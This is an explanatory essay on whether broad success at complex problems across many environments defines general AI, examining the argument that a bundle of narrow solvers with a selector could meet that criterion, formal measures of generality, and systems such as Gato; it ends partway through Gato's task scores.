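# Breadth and generality in AI: whether solving complex problems in many environments marks a general system

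## The criterion and the argument against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose competence extends beyond any set of tasks fixed in advance. Narrow AI, by contrast, is competent only at the tasks its makers built or trained it for, and people must rework it when the task changes. A chess engine is narrow because it beats every human player but cannot fill in a tax return, and more chess training would not help it do so. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI more precisely and whether any system already qualifies.

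One common criterion is that a system is general, rather than narrow, if it can solve complex problems in many environments. The standard objection is that an engineer could meet this criterion by collecting many narrow programs and adding a selector that determines which one runs, and the resulting machine would be no more general than its parts.

In this debate, a task is a goal and a way of scoring success. An environment is the setting that responds to the system's actions. For a chess program, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent, and the task is to win. Losing on purpose would be a different task in the same environment. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats a task as an environment plus a rule that scores everything that happened in it.

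A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, current benchmarks often test abilities other than the ones they are said to measure. Even so, as Majumdar observes, technical papers regularly use broad benchmark results as a proxy for generality, so that AGI comes to mean "high scores on many tasks".

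### Where the wording comes from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud. He used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book of research papers.

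That book required an AGI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to be able to "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and to be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. The breadth criterion keeps only the second requirement. Dropping the learning requirement matters most, because a fixed stock of programs looks weakest at learning to solve new problems.

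Goertzel also defined intelligence in general, more briefly, as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list this definition among some seventy others. It requires difficulty but does not plainly require variety, so a system with a few hard goals of one kind would arguably satisfy it. Legg and Hutter looked for what the seventy had in common and found an agent interacting with an environment, success at some goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments. From these they built their own definition, which rates an agent's intelligence by its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition requires variety but leaves out complexity. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) compares the two and finds in Goertzel's a practical, real-world emphasis that Hutter's all-encompassing approach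 somewhat loses. Korteling and colleagues combined complexity and variety in a 2021 definition, which Calderonio (2025) reproduces in *The Start Button Problem*: the capacity to achieve "complex goals in a wide range of environments".

People who quote Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence tend to leave out two details from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The first is that the range of environments consists of possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated", so an intelligent agent has to learn and adapt quickly. The second is that Legg and Hutter decline to list the capacities an agent needs, and treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success. The first detail counts against a fixed stock of programs, which is badly placed to deal with surprises. But because of the second, if a fixed stock did deal with them, the definition would give a critic no grounds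 to disqualify it for being a stock of programs.

Their formula also measures intelligence by degree, and its mathematical version gives each agent a number. It does not specify how wide a range of environments makes a system general, so anyone who uses it as a test for AGI has to add a threshold.

Several newer definitions set a threshold by comparing the system with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort such definitions partly by scope and partly by whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or to learn them. Definitions that require the system to do the tasks straight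 away are vulnerable because an engineer can in principle write a separate program for each task on a list. François Chollet's 2019 definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, belongs with the definitions based on learning.

Some definitions don't fit neatly on either side. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide systems into narrow ones, which perform clearly scoped tasks, and general ones, which can also perform metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this yes-or-no division and propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The top level covers all human cognitive tasks. But because the scale counts mastered tasks, a large enough collection of narrow programs could move up the levels.

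### The Kludge AI and the combination hypothesis

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *What is AGI?* by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. He tried to explain general intelligence by describing a machine without it. He imagined combining many of the best narrow algorithms of the day into a massive "Kludge AI", a kludge being a clumsy assembly of parts. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few.

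Muehlhauser thought Google might be trying to build such a system. Alfred Spector, the company's head of research, had proposed what he called the combination hypothesis. Google had a large store of linked facts, software for parsing language, neural networks, and a stream of feedback from users. Spector said that combining all of these and keeping humans in the loop makes the systems intelligent. But the humans do some of the adapting.

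Muehlhauser wrote that the Kludge AI would not (yet) have general intelligence because it would not necessarily be able to solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments" or to transfer learning from one domain to another. The first objection is about breadth. He described the Kludge AI as terrible at most tasks, so it fails the breadth criterion and is not a counterexample to it. The objection about transfer (the gain or loss on one task that comes from having learned another) goes further, because a system could lack transfer no matter how many tasks it could do.

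He did not count the system's uneven abilities against it, noting that most people are also terrible or mediocre at most things and far above average at a few. He also did not expect its abilities to be unrelated, since more hardware could improve it in many domains at once. That would produce correlations between its scores similar to those psychologists find in people.

For a working test, Muehlhauser leaned towards AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of whether machines could do the jobs people do for pay. He suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. This test seems especially easy for a collection of narrow programs, which would need only one program per exam and a selector to identify the exam. Muehlhauser expected an AGI to pass by training itself in each skill, but the exam results alone would not show whether it had done so.

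Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, restates the worry in general terms. One weakness of definitions based on task breadth, he writes, is that very large collections of narrow capabilities can approximate them "without satisfying whatever the definition was meant to capture". However, approximating a definition is weaker than satisfying it, and Kriuk does not settle what the definition was meant to capture. He finds a similar weakness in definitions based on learning, which a system might meet by merely simulating learning after sufficiently broad training. Defining generality by learning instead of task performance therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

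### The premises

A bundle is a set of many narrow solvers plus a selector that decides which one to run. The bundle argument is as follows:

1. A criterion for AGI must exclude every narrow system.
2. A bundle can solve many complex problems in many environments.
3. A bundle is narrow.

So the ability to solve many complex problems in many environments fails as a criterion for AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but how to read "can" depends on what "every narrow system" covers. If it includes systems that nobody has built, a possible bundle is enough. Otherwise, somebody has to build the bundle.

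To reject the premise that a criterion must exclude every narrow system, a defender of the criterion has to show that a test with exceptions is still useful. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, offers a helpful comparison with biologists, who study viruses without a crisp definition of life. A defender would still have to say how many exceptions are too many.

To reject the premise that a bundle of narrow solvers can solve complex problems in many environments, a critic has to argue that such bundles have limits. The number of solvers needed might grow beyond what anyone could build. Real problems might require several skills at once, in combinations that a selector running one program at a time could not handle. Or a selector able to send any problem to the right solver might itself have to be generally intelligent, in which case the machine is no longer a bundle of narrow parts.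 A critic could also take "many environments" as Legg and Hutter meant it, to include environments that nobody foresaw.

**Is a bundle narrow?** Anyone who rejects this premise has to show that a whole can be general even though its parts are not. Burnell and colleagues give that view some support. They recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools and modules, and point out that the human brain has modules too. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) revives something close to Spector's idea. It argues that a society of specialist systems may show many of the useful properties of AGI, provided it covers enough domains, resolves conflicts among the specialists and transfers structured information between them. A system that met these demanding conditions would be doing much more than selecting among specialists. When Big Technology asked Demis Hassabis,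 the head of Google DeepMind, whether a model with a lot of hard-coded content could ever count as AGI, he first said no, then said it depends what "a lot" means.

The word "narrow" can also change meaning partway through the argument. If it means "able to do only a few things", a bundle that solves many complex problems is not narrow, and the second and third premises contradict each other. The argument works only if "narrow" has a sense in which a system can be both broad and narrow. Goertzel's term "closed-scope" provides one. It describes a system tied to a fixed range of tasks, however large. He applied it to the language models of 2023, whose range he thought was broader than any individual human mind's but still limited to the kinds of task that have examples on the internet. The question of whether a broad system is still narrow also arises for any single network trained on a long,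 fixed list of tasks, such as DeepMind's Gato of 2022.

Kriuk reaches a similar conclusion by asking who does the adapting. He defines a system as narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances call for different behaviour. A bundle whose engineers add a solver for each new task is therefore narrow at any size. Kriuk accepts that large general-purpose models are mostly narrow too, since people prompt and fine-tune them for each new use. The definition also seems uncomfortably close to counting a new employee as narrow for needing fresh instructions from a manager.

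### As a definition and as evidence

The strength of the bundle argument depends on whether the criterion is offered as a definition or as evidence. If being general just means solving complex problems in many environments, one counterexample refutes the criterion, even an imaginary one. But someone may mean only that success across many environments makes a system more likely to be general. An imaginary bundle doesn't refute that claim, which depends on how often narrow systems achieve the same success. If bundles that broad are rare or impractical, the criterion still holds as evidence.

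To illustrate the difference, suppose an assessor is examining 1,000 systems, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow. Before any test, a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. The assessor sets a broad range of complex tasks, and 90 of the 100 general systems pass.

Now suppose that bundles are hard to build, and only 9 of the 900 narrow systems pass. Of the 99 systems that pass, 90 are general, so a pass raises the chance that a system is general from 10% to about 91%. Suppose instead that bundles are easy to build and common, and 450 narrow systems pass. Then 90 of the 540 systems that pass are general, and a pass raises the chance to only about 17%. A pass is much weaker evidence in the second case, even though the test is the same and the general systems do equally well on it. As a definition, the criterion fails in both cases, because even one narrow system passing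 is enough to refute it.

The main question is therefore what share of narrow systems would pass, and experts have judged this poorly in the past. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, though they added that there might be some trick to it. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a grandmaster-strength program would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. MIRI cites both, and Muehlhauser adds that, had he been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have taken a driverless car like Google's for a sign of AGI. Google built its car partly by mapping almost every road in advance. In each case, a narrow system could do the task in a way that experts had missed or discounted.

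Chess and driving are single tasks, and fewer narrow systems should pass a test that requires many different tasks. But once the tasks are public, developers can build a solver for each one, and the pass rate rises again.

The difference between defining general intelligence and giving evidence for it also bears on a dispute from early 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for human-level AI is clear. Johnson of UC San Diego reports that they assess a series of increasingly demanding kinds of evidence rather than look for one decisive test. The series runs from adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they judge that leading language models already meet the first two levels. A reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival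 have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmark success does not by itself imply general intelligence. That is correct, and it would be enough to refute a definition that equated the two. But Chen, Belkin and colleagues are arguing from accumulated evidence, so their critics also need a reason to think that systems without general intelligence would often do as well.

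## Measuring complexity and variety

The number of narrow systems that would pass a test of complex problems in many environments depends on which problems count as complex and how the assessor picks the environments. Researchers use "complex" in at least five senses, and a problem can be complex in one sense and simple in another.

### Five senses of "complex"

The easiest way to measure a problem's complexity is to count the states it can be in. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, more than any computer could store. But a large number of states does not make a problem hard. A laptop can alphabetise a list of 100 names almost instantly, even though the names can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders.

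Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million 7s in a row have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million random digits have about the highest possible, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of digits itself. By this measure, pure noise is more complex than any book of the same length. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) avoids this by defining complexity as a rich variety of patterns. A pattern in an object is, roughly, a way of producing it from parts that are together simpler than the object. The 7s have one obvious pattern and the random digits have none, so neither is complex by this definition.

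Complexity theorists instead study how the computation a problem needs grows with its size. A standard example is satisfiability, which 许 (2026) explains with a set of switches and a list of rules in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in the named position. The task is to find a setting that makes every rule hold, or show that none exists. Ten switches allow about 1,000 combinations, each extra switch doubles the number, and a few hundred switches allow more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that one of its AI models found.

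The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) doesn't make any real satisfiability problem easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm uses a better method than trying every combination. Even the better of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could hold in memory. An algorithm can therefore lower a problem's theoretical hardness without making it easier to solve in practice.

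Ranking tasks by how difficult people find them gives yet another order. Few adults can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, and a toddler can recognise a parent from an unfamiliar angle, but for decades computers could do only the multiplication.

Finally, an assessor can measure a task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to report the task length at which a model fails half the time. It is a good guide to whether a system can stay on course during a long task. However, it reflects the method a person would use, and a machine may have a shorter one. For example, a calculator needs less than a second for sums that would take a clerk a week.

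Chess, Go and protein structure are useful test cases because specialised programs mastered all three. The protein problem is to predict the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into.

| Sense of "complex" | Chess | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | About 10⁴⁴ positions | About 10¹⁷⁰ positions | By one well-known estimate, 10³⁰⁰ shapes for a single protein |
| Shortest description | A few pages of rules | A few sentences of rules | Basic physics plus the sequence of the chain |
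| Computation for an exact solution | No fast method known for large boards | No fast method known for large boards | No fast method known, even for simplified models |
| Difficulty for people | Years of training | Years of training | Experts could not do it reliably without laboratory work |
| Human working time | Hours per game | Hours, sometimes days, per game | Months or years in the laboratory |

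All three problems are enormous when measured by number of states but fairly simple when measured by length of description. A program that plays perfect chess is quite short, since it only has to follow every line of play to the end, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a 2020 contest about as accurately as laboratory methods. None of these programs could do the others' tasks. The protein problem had the longest working time of the three, but a narrow program could still do well on it by skipping the laboratory work.

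All three problems have a clear score and a plentiful supply of practice games or solved examples. None of the five senses of complexity measures these features, which may matter more to a specialised program than any kind of complexity. Complexity alone therefore gives a critic of the bundle argument little help against the premise that narrow solvers can handle complex problems. The critic has to rely on the variety of the problems, or on problems that lack these features.

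### AI-complete problems

Some researchers hoped to identify single problems that only a general system could solve. Fanya Montalvo called such problems "AI-complete", by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. Erik Mueller applied the same idea to AI in his 1987 dissertation, writing that solving any one of these problems would solve all the others. If he was right, a single AI-complete task could replace a broad test, and a bundle that could do it would contain a general system.

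In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy made the idea more exact by defining a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem they can solve can be efficiently converted into it. No one can use complexity theory to check whether a candidate meets the second condition, because most of these problems have no exact formulation. Sven Groppe and Sarika Jain instead count a problem as AI-complete if matching people at it requires AGI. That may be a fair description, but it can't help define AGI, because one has to know what AGI is before applying it.

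The usual candidates included computer vision, understanding language, translation, driving, and coping with unexpected circumstances. Narrow systems solved several of these, at least in part. By 2015 specialised networks had matched people on a standard test of naming objects in photographs. Translation was a candidate because a good translator seems to need to understand the text and the world it describes, but within a few years programs that could only translate were good enough for everyday use.

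A defender of AI-completeness can reply that those programs solved only restricted versions of the problems. Expert systems of the 1980s did the same, and they failed in situations their makers had not planned for. Language models now translate far better and can also do many other things, which is roughly what the idea of AI-completeness would predict. But the reply is hard to test if people decide which version of a problem is the real one only after a narrow program has solved the other. Coping with unexpected circumstances has held up best as a candidate for an AI-complete problem, perhaps because it is hardly a task. It has no fixed goal or score, and it is close to a synonym for generality.

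### The mathematical results of 2026

General-purpose language models produced the leading mathematics results of 2026. Mathematics had looked like another field for specialised programs in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem such a model had resolved, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof shows that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On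 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to produce its Navier–Stokes proof, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). It had not designed them for the Navier–Stokes equations. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of trying the same model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents reached the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

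A month later OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives the number as 377, and Williams gives it as 706. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to the company, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Later in October OpenAI published the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis alongside results in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

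The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, which Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes as a large language model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code.

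None of these announcements credits a program built only for mathematics. Anthropic sells Claude for all kinds of work. OpenAI calls the model behind its October results an "internal frontier model", intends to release it, and evaluates such models on other sciences too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in professional work, coding and computer use, so the model that wrote the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean is also one of the leading models for programming. Specialised software was used only to check the results. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but it cannot find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by itself.

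### Whether complexity now goes with generality

In practice, complexity and generality were much more closely linked in 2026 than in the years of Deep Blue and AlphaGo. In those years, a machine that solved a famously complex problem was likely to be a specialised program, but by late 2026 a machine proof of a famous conjecture was likely to come from a general-purpose model. The single prompts also suggest that OpenAI did very little of the rework that a narrow system would have needed between one open problem and the next.

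This evidence comes from one year and mostly from one subject, and it partly reflects where companies spend their money. If the largest laboratories put nearly all their computing power into general-purpose models, those models will produce most of the records, whether or not the problems require generality. It is logically possible to build a system that only proves theorems.

A general-purpose model may also be less general than its name suggests. Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

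Experts may also have misjudged what the problems require, as they once did with chess. One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine reports that it needed none and instead drew on hidden connections between old ones. The problem may have been less demanding than it looked, but the ability to connect distant ideas could also count as a kind of breadth. The proof alone doesn't establish which interpretation is right.

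People had already posed all the famous problems on this list. *Open Ended Intelligence* argues that general intelligence starts before problem-solving, with forming or identifying the problems. On that view, even a system that solved every open conjecture it was given would have shown only part of what a general system does.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence deals with variety by adding up an agent's success in every environment that a computer program could simulate. As Goertzel restates it, with slightly simpler notation here, the formula is:

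Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and the latest action and returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
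- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weight halves with each extra bit in an environment's description, so simple environments count most. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. An agent would need perfect scores in 1,024 20-bit environments to make up for failing in one 10-bit environment. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but it fits awkwardly with a criterion that requires complex problems.

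An environment that is simple to describe can still be hard to do well in. Chess against a perfect opponent has a much shorter description than chess against a particular grandmaster, because the program describing the second environment has to include the grandmaster's habits. Yet the grandmaster is probably easier to beat.

The weighting also allows a lookup table, which nobody would call general, to score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of the simplest environments carries almost all the weight. In each of them, an agent collects almost all the reward it will ever get within some finite number of steps. If the observations and rewards come from finite lists, an engineer could in principle write down a good action for every history up to that length. The resulting table would be impossibly large, but its size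 and the computation it needs don't affect its score.

A more serious difficulty is that K(μ) depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. For Kolmogorov complexity alone, the choice often matters little, because changing the language changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. But the formula puts K(μ) in an exponent, where a change of that size can reverse a ranking.

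Suppose that one language has a short command for chess, so that the chess environment takes 5 bits to describe and a certain maze takes 25. Chess then has about a million (2²⁰) times the weight of the maze, so a program that can only play chess outranks one that can only run the maze. In a language with a short command for the maze and none for chess, the maze program ranks higher, although neither program has changed.

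Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that the measure can be biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter, one of the measure's inventors, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even a chess program with no other abilities, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. They also proved that on some machines AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, scores close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. An assessor would probably choose a machine that seems natural, but researchers have no agreed way of telling which machines are natural enough.

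### Goertzel's degree of generality

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, observes that people and practical AI systems are partly universal and partly specialised for particular goals and environments. His measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", therefore replaces Legg and Hutter's fixed weights with two sets that the assessor supplies, one for environments and one for goals within each environment. An "efficient" version divides the agent's success by the computing resources it used, which would heavily penalise a gigantic table.

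Goertzel writes that this formally captures the idea of achieving complex goals in complex environments. But whether it does depends on the assessor, who could put all the weight on easy goals in simple environments.

The same 2010 paper offers a separate measure of the "degree of generality", meant to allow a rigorous distinction between general and narrow AI. His 2021 review gives the formula, under the name "intellectual breadth". It starts from contexts, where a context is an environment, a goal and a period of time. Write w(c) for the weight of context c and s(c) for the reward that the agent expects there per unit of resources. The share of the agent's weighted success that comes from context c is:

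p(c) = w(c) × s(c) ÷ the sum of w × s over all contexts

The agent's breadth is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Entropy measures how evenly something spreads. If all of an agent's success comes from one context, its breadth is 0 bits. If its success spreads evenly over N contexts, its breadth is log₂ N bits.

If 1,000 contexts have equal weights and every system uses the same resources in each, a chess engine that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits. A bundle that succeeds fully in 700 contexts and fails in the rest has a breadth of about 9.45 bits, and a learner that does equally well in all 1,000 has about 9.97. The measure ranks the three sensibly, but it places the bundle far above the chess engine and only about half a bit below the learner. If the assessor uses only the 700 contexts that the bundle covers, the bundle and the learner tie.

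Goertzel describes breadth as largely independent of how capable a system is. The learner in the example has the same breadth whether it scores 0.7 in every context or 0.01. Improvement can even reduce breadth. An agent that scores 0.5 in each of two contexts has a breadth of 1 bit. If its score rises to 1 in one context and stays the same in the other, its breadth falls to about 0.92 bits. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the measure sets no threshold for generality.

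### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Both measures need somebody to choose the weights, either directly or through a reference machine. Majumdar argues that no measure can avoid this. He defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, with stated limits on computing power, memory, time and other resources. A task distribution specifies which tasks are possible and how likely each one is. Without a distribution, he argues, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false.

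Part of his case is a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI as the ability to solve any problem. If "any" has no limits, the definition includes problems that no computer program can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If "any" means any problem within some range, what counts as AGI depends entirely on the range chosen. *Open Ended Intelligence* argues similarly that there can't be a universal goal, because actions that serve some goals frustrate others, as when a program that plays chess to win does badly at the task of losing.

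Which system has the higher average score can depend on the distribution of test tasks. Suppose a bundle scores 1 on every task on its list and 0 on all others, while a learner scores 0.7 on every task. If listed tasks make up a share p of the test, the bundle averages p and the learner averages 0.7, so the bundle has the higher average whenever listed tasks exceed 70% of the test.

Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the level a system reaches on nearly all tasks. In the last two columns below, "nearly all" means 90%.

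| Listed tasks as a share of the test | Bundle's average | Learner's average | Level the bundle reaches on at least 90% of tasks | Level the learner reaches on at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The stricter measure raises the share of listed tasks that the bundle needs from just over 70% to 90%. It also makes the result sensitive to small changes, since the bundle scores 1 at exactly 90% and 0 at 89.9%, although its average falls by only 0.001. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for a group of tasks that a system fails and that a tiny change in the distribution can introduce. He argues that because of such sets, no system can be an AGI under every distribution.

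The learner in this example lacks any such weakness only because it scores 0.7 everywhere by assumption. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no real learner could do that on every conceivable task, so "everywhere" has to mean everywhere within some range of tasks.

Generality is relative to a distribution of tasks, but some distributions are better choices than others. Paid jobs are a more informative set of tasks than a list written by the developer, and an assessor who wants to know how a system will cope in a hospital should draw tasks from hospitals. If the tasks are public, p can rise to 1, and the assessor can then infer very little from the result about any other set of tasks.

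An assessor who has no idea what p will be might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bundle's expected score is then 0.5 and the learner's is 0.7. That seems a good reason to prefer the learner, but Majumdar could fairly answer that this assumption is one more choice of distribution.

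## Systems made of many narrow skills

The bundle argument depends on the premise that a collection of narrow solvers can handle many complex problems in many environments. Engineers have built several kinds of system that come close to this. They differ mainly in how they select which skill to use. Some use a set of rules, some use a language model, and others are a single network that selects among its own skills based on its input.

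### Rules that pick a program

Voice assistants of the 2010s matched each request to one they expected and passed it to a program for that task, such as setting timers, playing music or reporting the weather. Outside developers could add their own programs, and by 2019 Amazon's Alexa had more than 100,000 of them. Few people would have called Alexa general, but that may be partly because most of its programs were very simple.

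A web page that runs a chess engine, a Go program and AlphaFold could handle three famously complex problems. To choose the right program, it would only need to distinguish between chess positions, Go positions and amino acid sequences, and a programmer could write those rules in an afternoon. So the premise is true at least for tasks that are easy to recognise and that somebody has prepared the system to handle. If a request fits none of the rules, the page can't handle it until a person adds a program and a rule, as with Muehlhauser's imaginary Kludge AI.

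### Language models that call other programs

A language model can select which skill to use without a rule for each case. An early example is the system in *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), which combines ChatGPT with specialised models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. ChatGPT splits a request into subtasks, picks a model for each based on their descriptions, runs the models and summarises the results. Describing a photograph aloud, for example, requires a model that captions images and then one that turns text into speech.

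HuggingGPT is a poor example of a general-looking system with only narrow parts. Its specialised models are narrow, but it also includes ChatGPT, which is much broader than any of them.

Newer systems use a selector trained for the job. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, that manages other models and tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, while OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5 scored 35.1%. It also worked well with tools that were not in its training. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of language models that coordinate a team of more powerful ones. The fastest version picks a single model from the team for each request, as a bundle does.

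According to the report, Fugu performs as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 on several benchmarks. But Fugu's workers are leading general-purpose models, so its results provide very little evidence about what a collection of narrow programs could do.

### Why a mixture of experts is not a bundle

Many large language models use a design called a "mixture of experts", mainly to save computation, though the name suggests a bundle of specialists. Each layer of the network contains several blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token.

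Each solver in a bundle can do a whole task by itself, but an expert in Mixtral only produces numbers for the next layer to work on. Engineers train the experts and routers together on the same text, without assigning subjects to the experts. When Mistral checked which experts its model used, it found almost the same distribution for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. A network of this kind might still be narrow, but having "experts" isn't evidence that it is.

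### How DeepMind made Gato

DeepMind's Gato is the best-known attempt to put the skills of many specialists into one network. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind kept it small so that it could control a real robot without much delay.

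Gato processes sequences of tokens, which can be pieces of words, patches of images, button presses or joint movements. It learned to predict the next token whenever that token was text or an action. To play a game, it takes in the screen, predicts a button press, and repeats this with each new screen.

Most of Gato's training data came from other AI systems. For each Atari game, the researchers trained a specialist by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, and recorded about 20,000 of its games over 200 million steps of practice. Across the control tasks, they found it effective to keep only the attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained reward. Gato learned by imitating the recordings, without practising itself. Control tasks made up about 85% of its training data, and text and images the rest.

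### The 604 tasks and the scores

The paper reports 604 control tasks, although its list of datasets adds up to 596. Many of the tasks are very similar to one another. DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, supplied 254. In most of its levels, the map hardly changes between attempts, apart from details such as wall colours and lighting. Another 110 tasks come from four versions of one set of physics exercises, and 38 more use variants of three simulated bodies with different limbs missing. These three groups make up about two-thirds of the list.

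Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the specialist's level. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The averages for some of the groups were as follows:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
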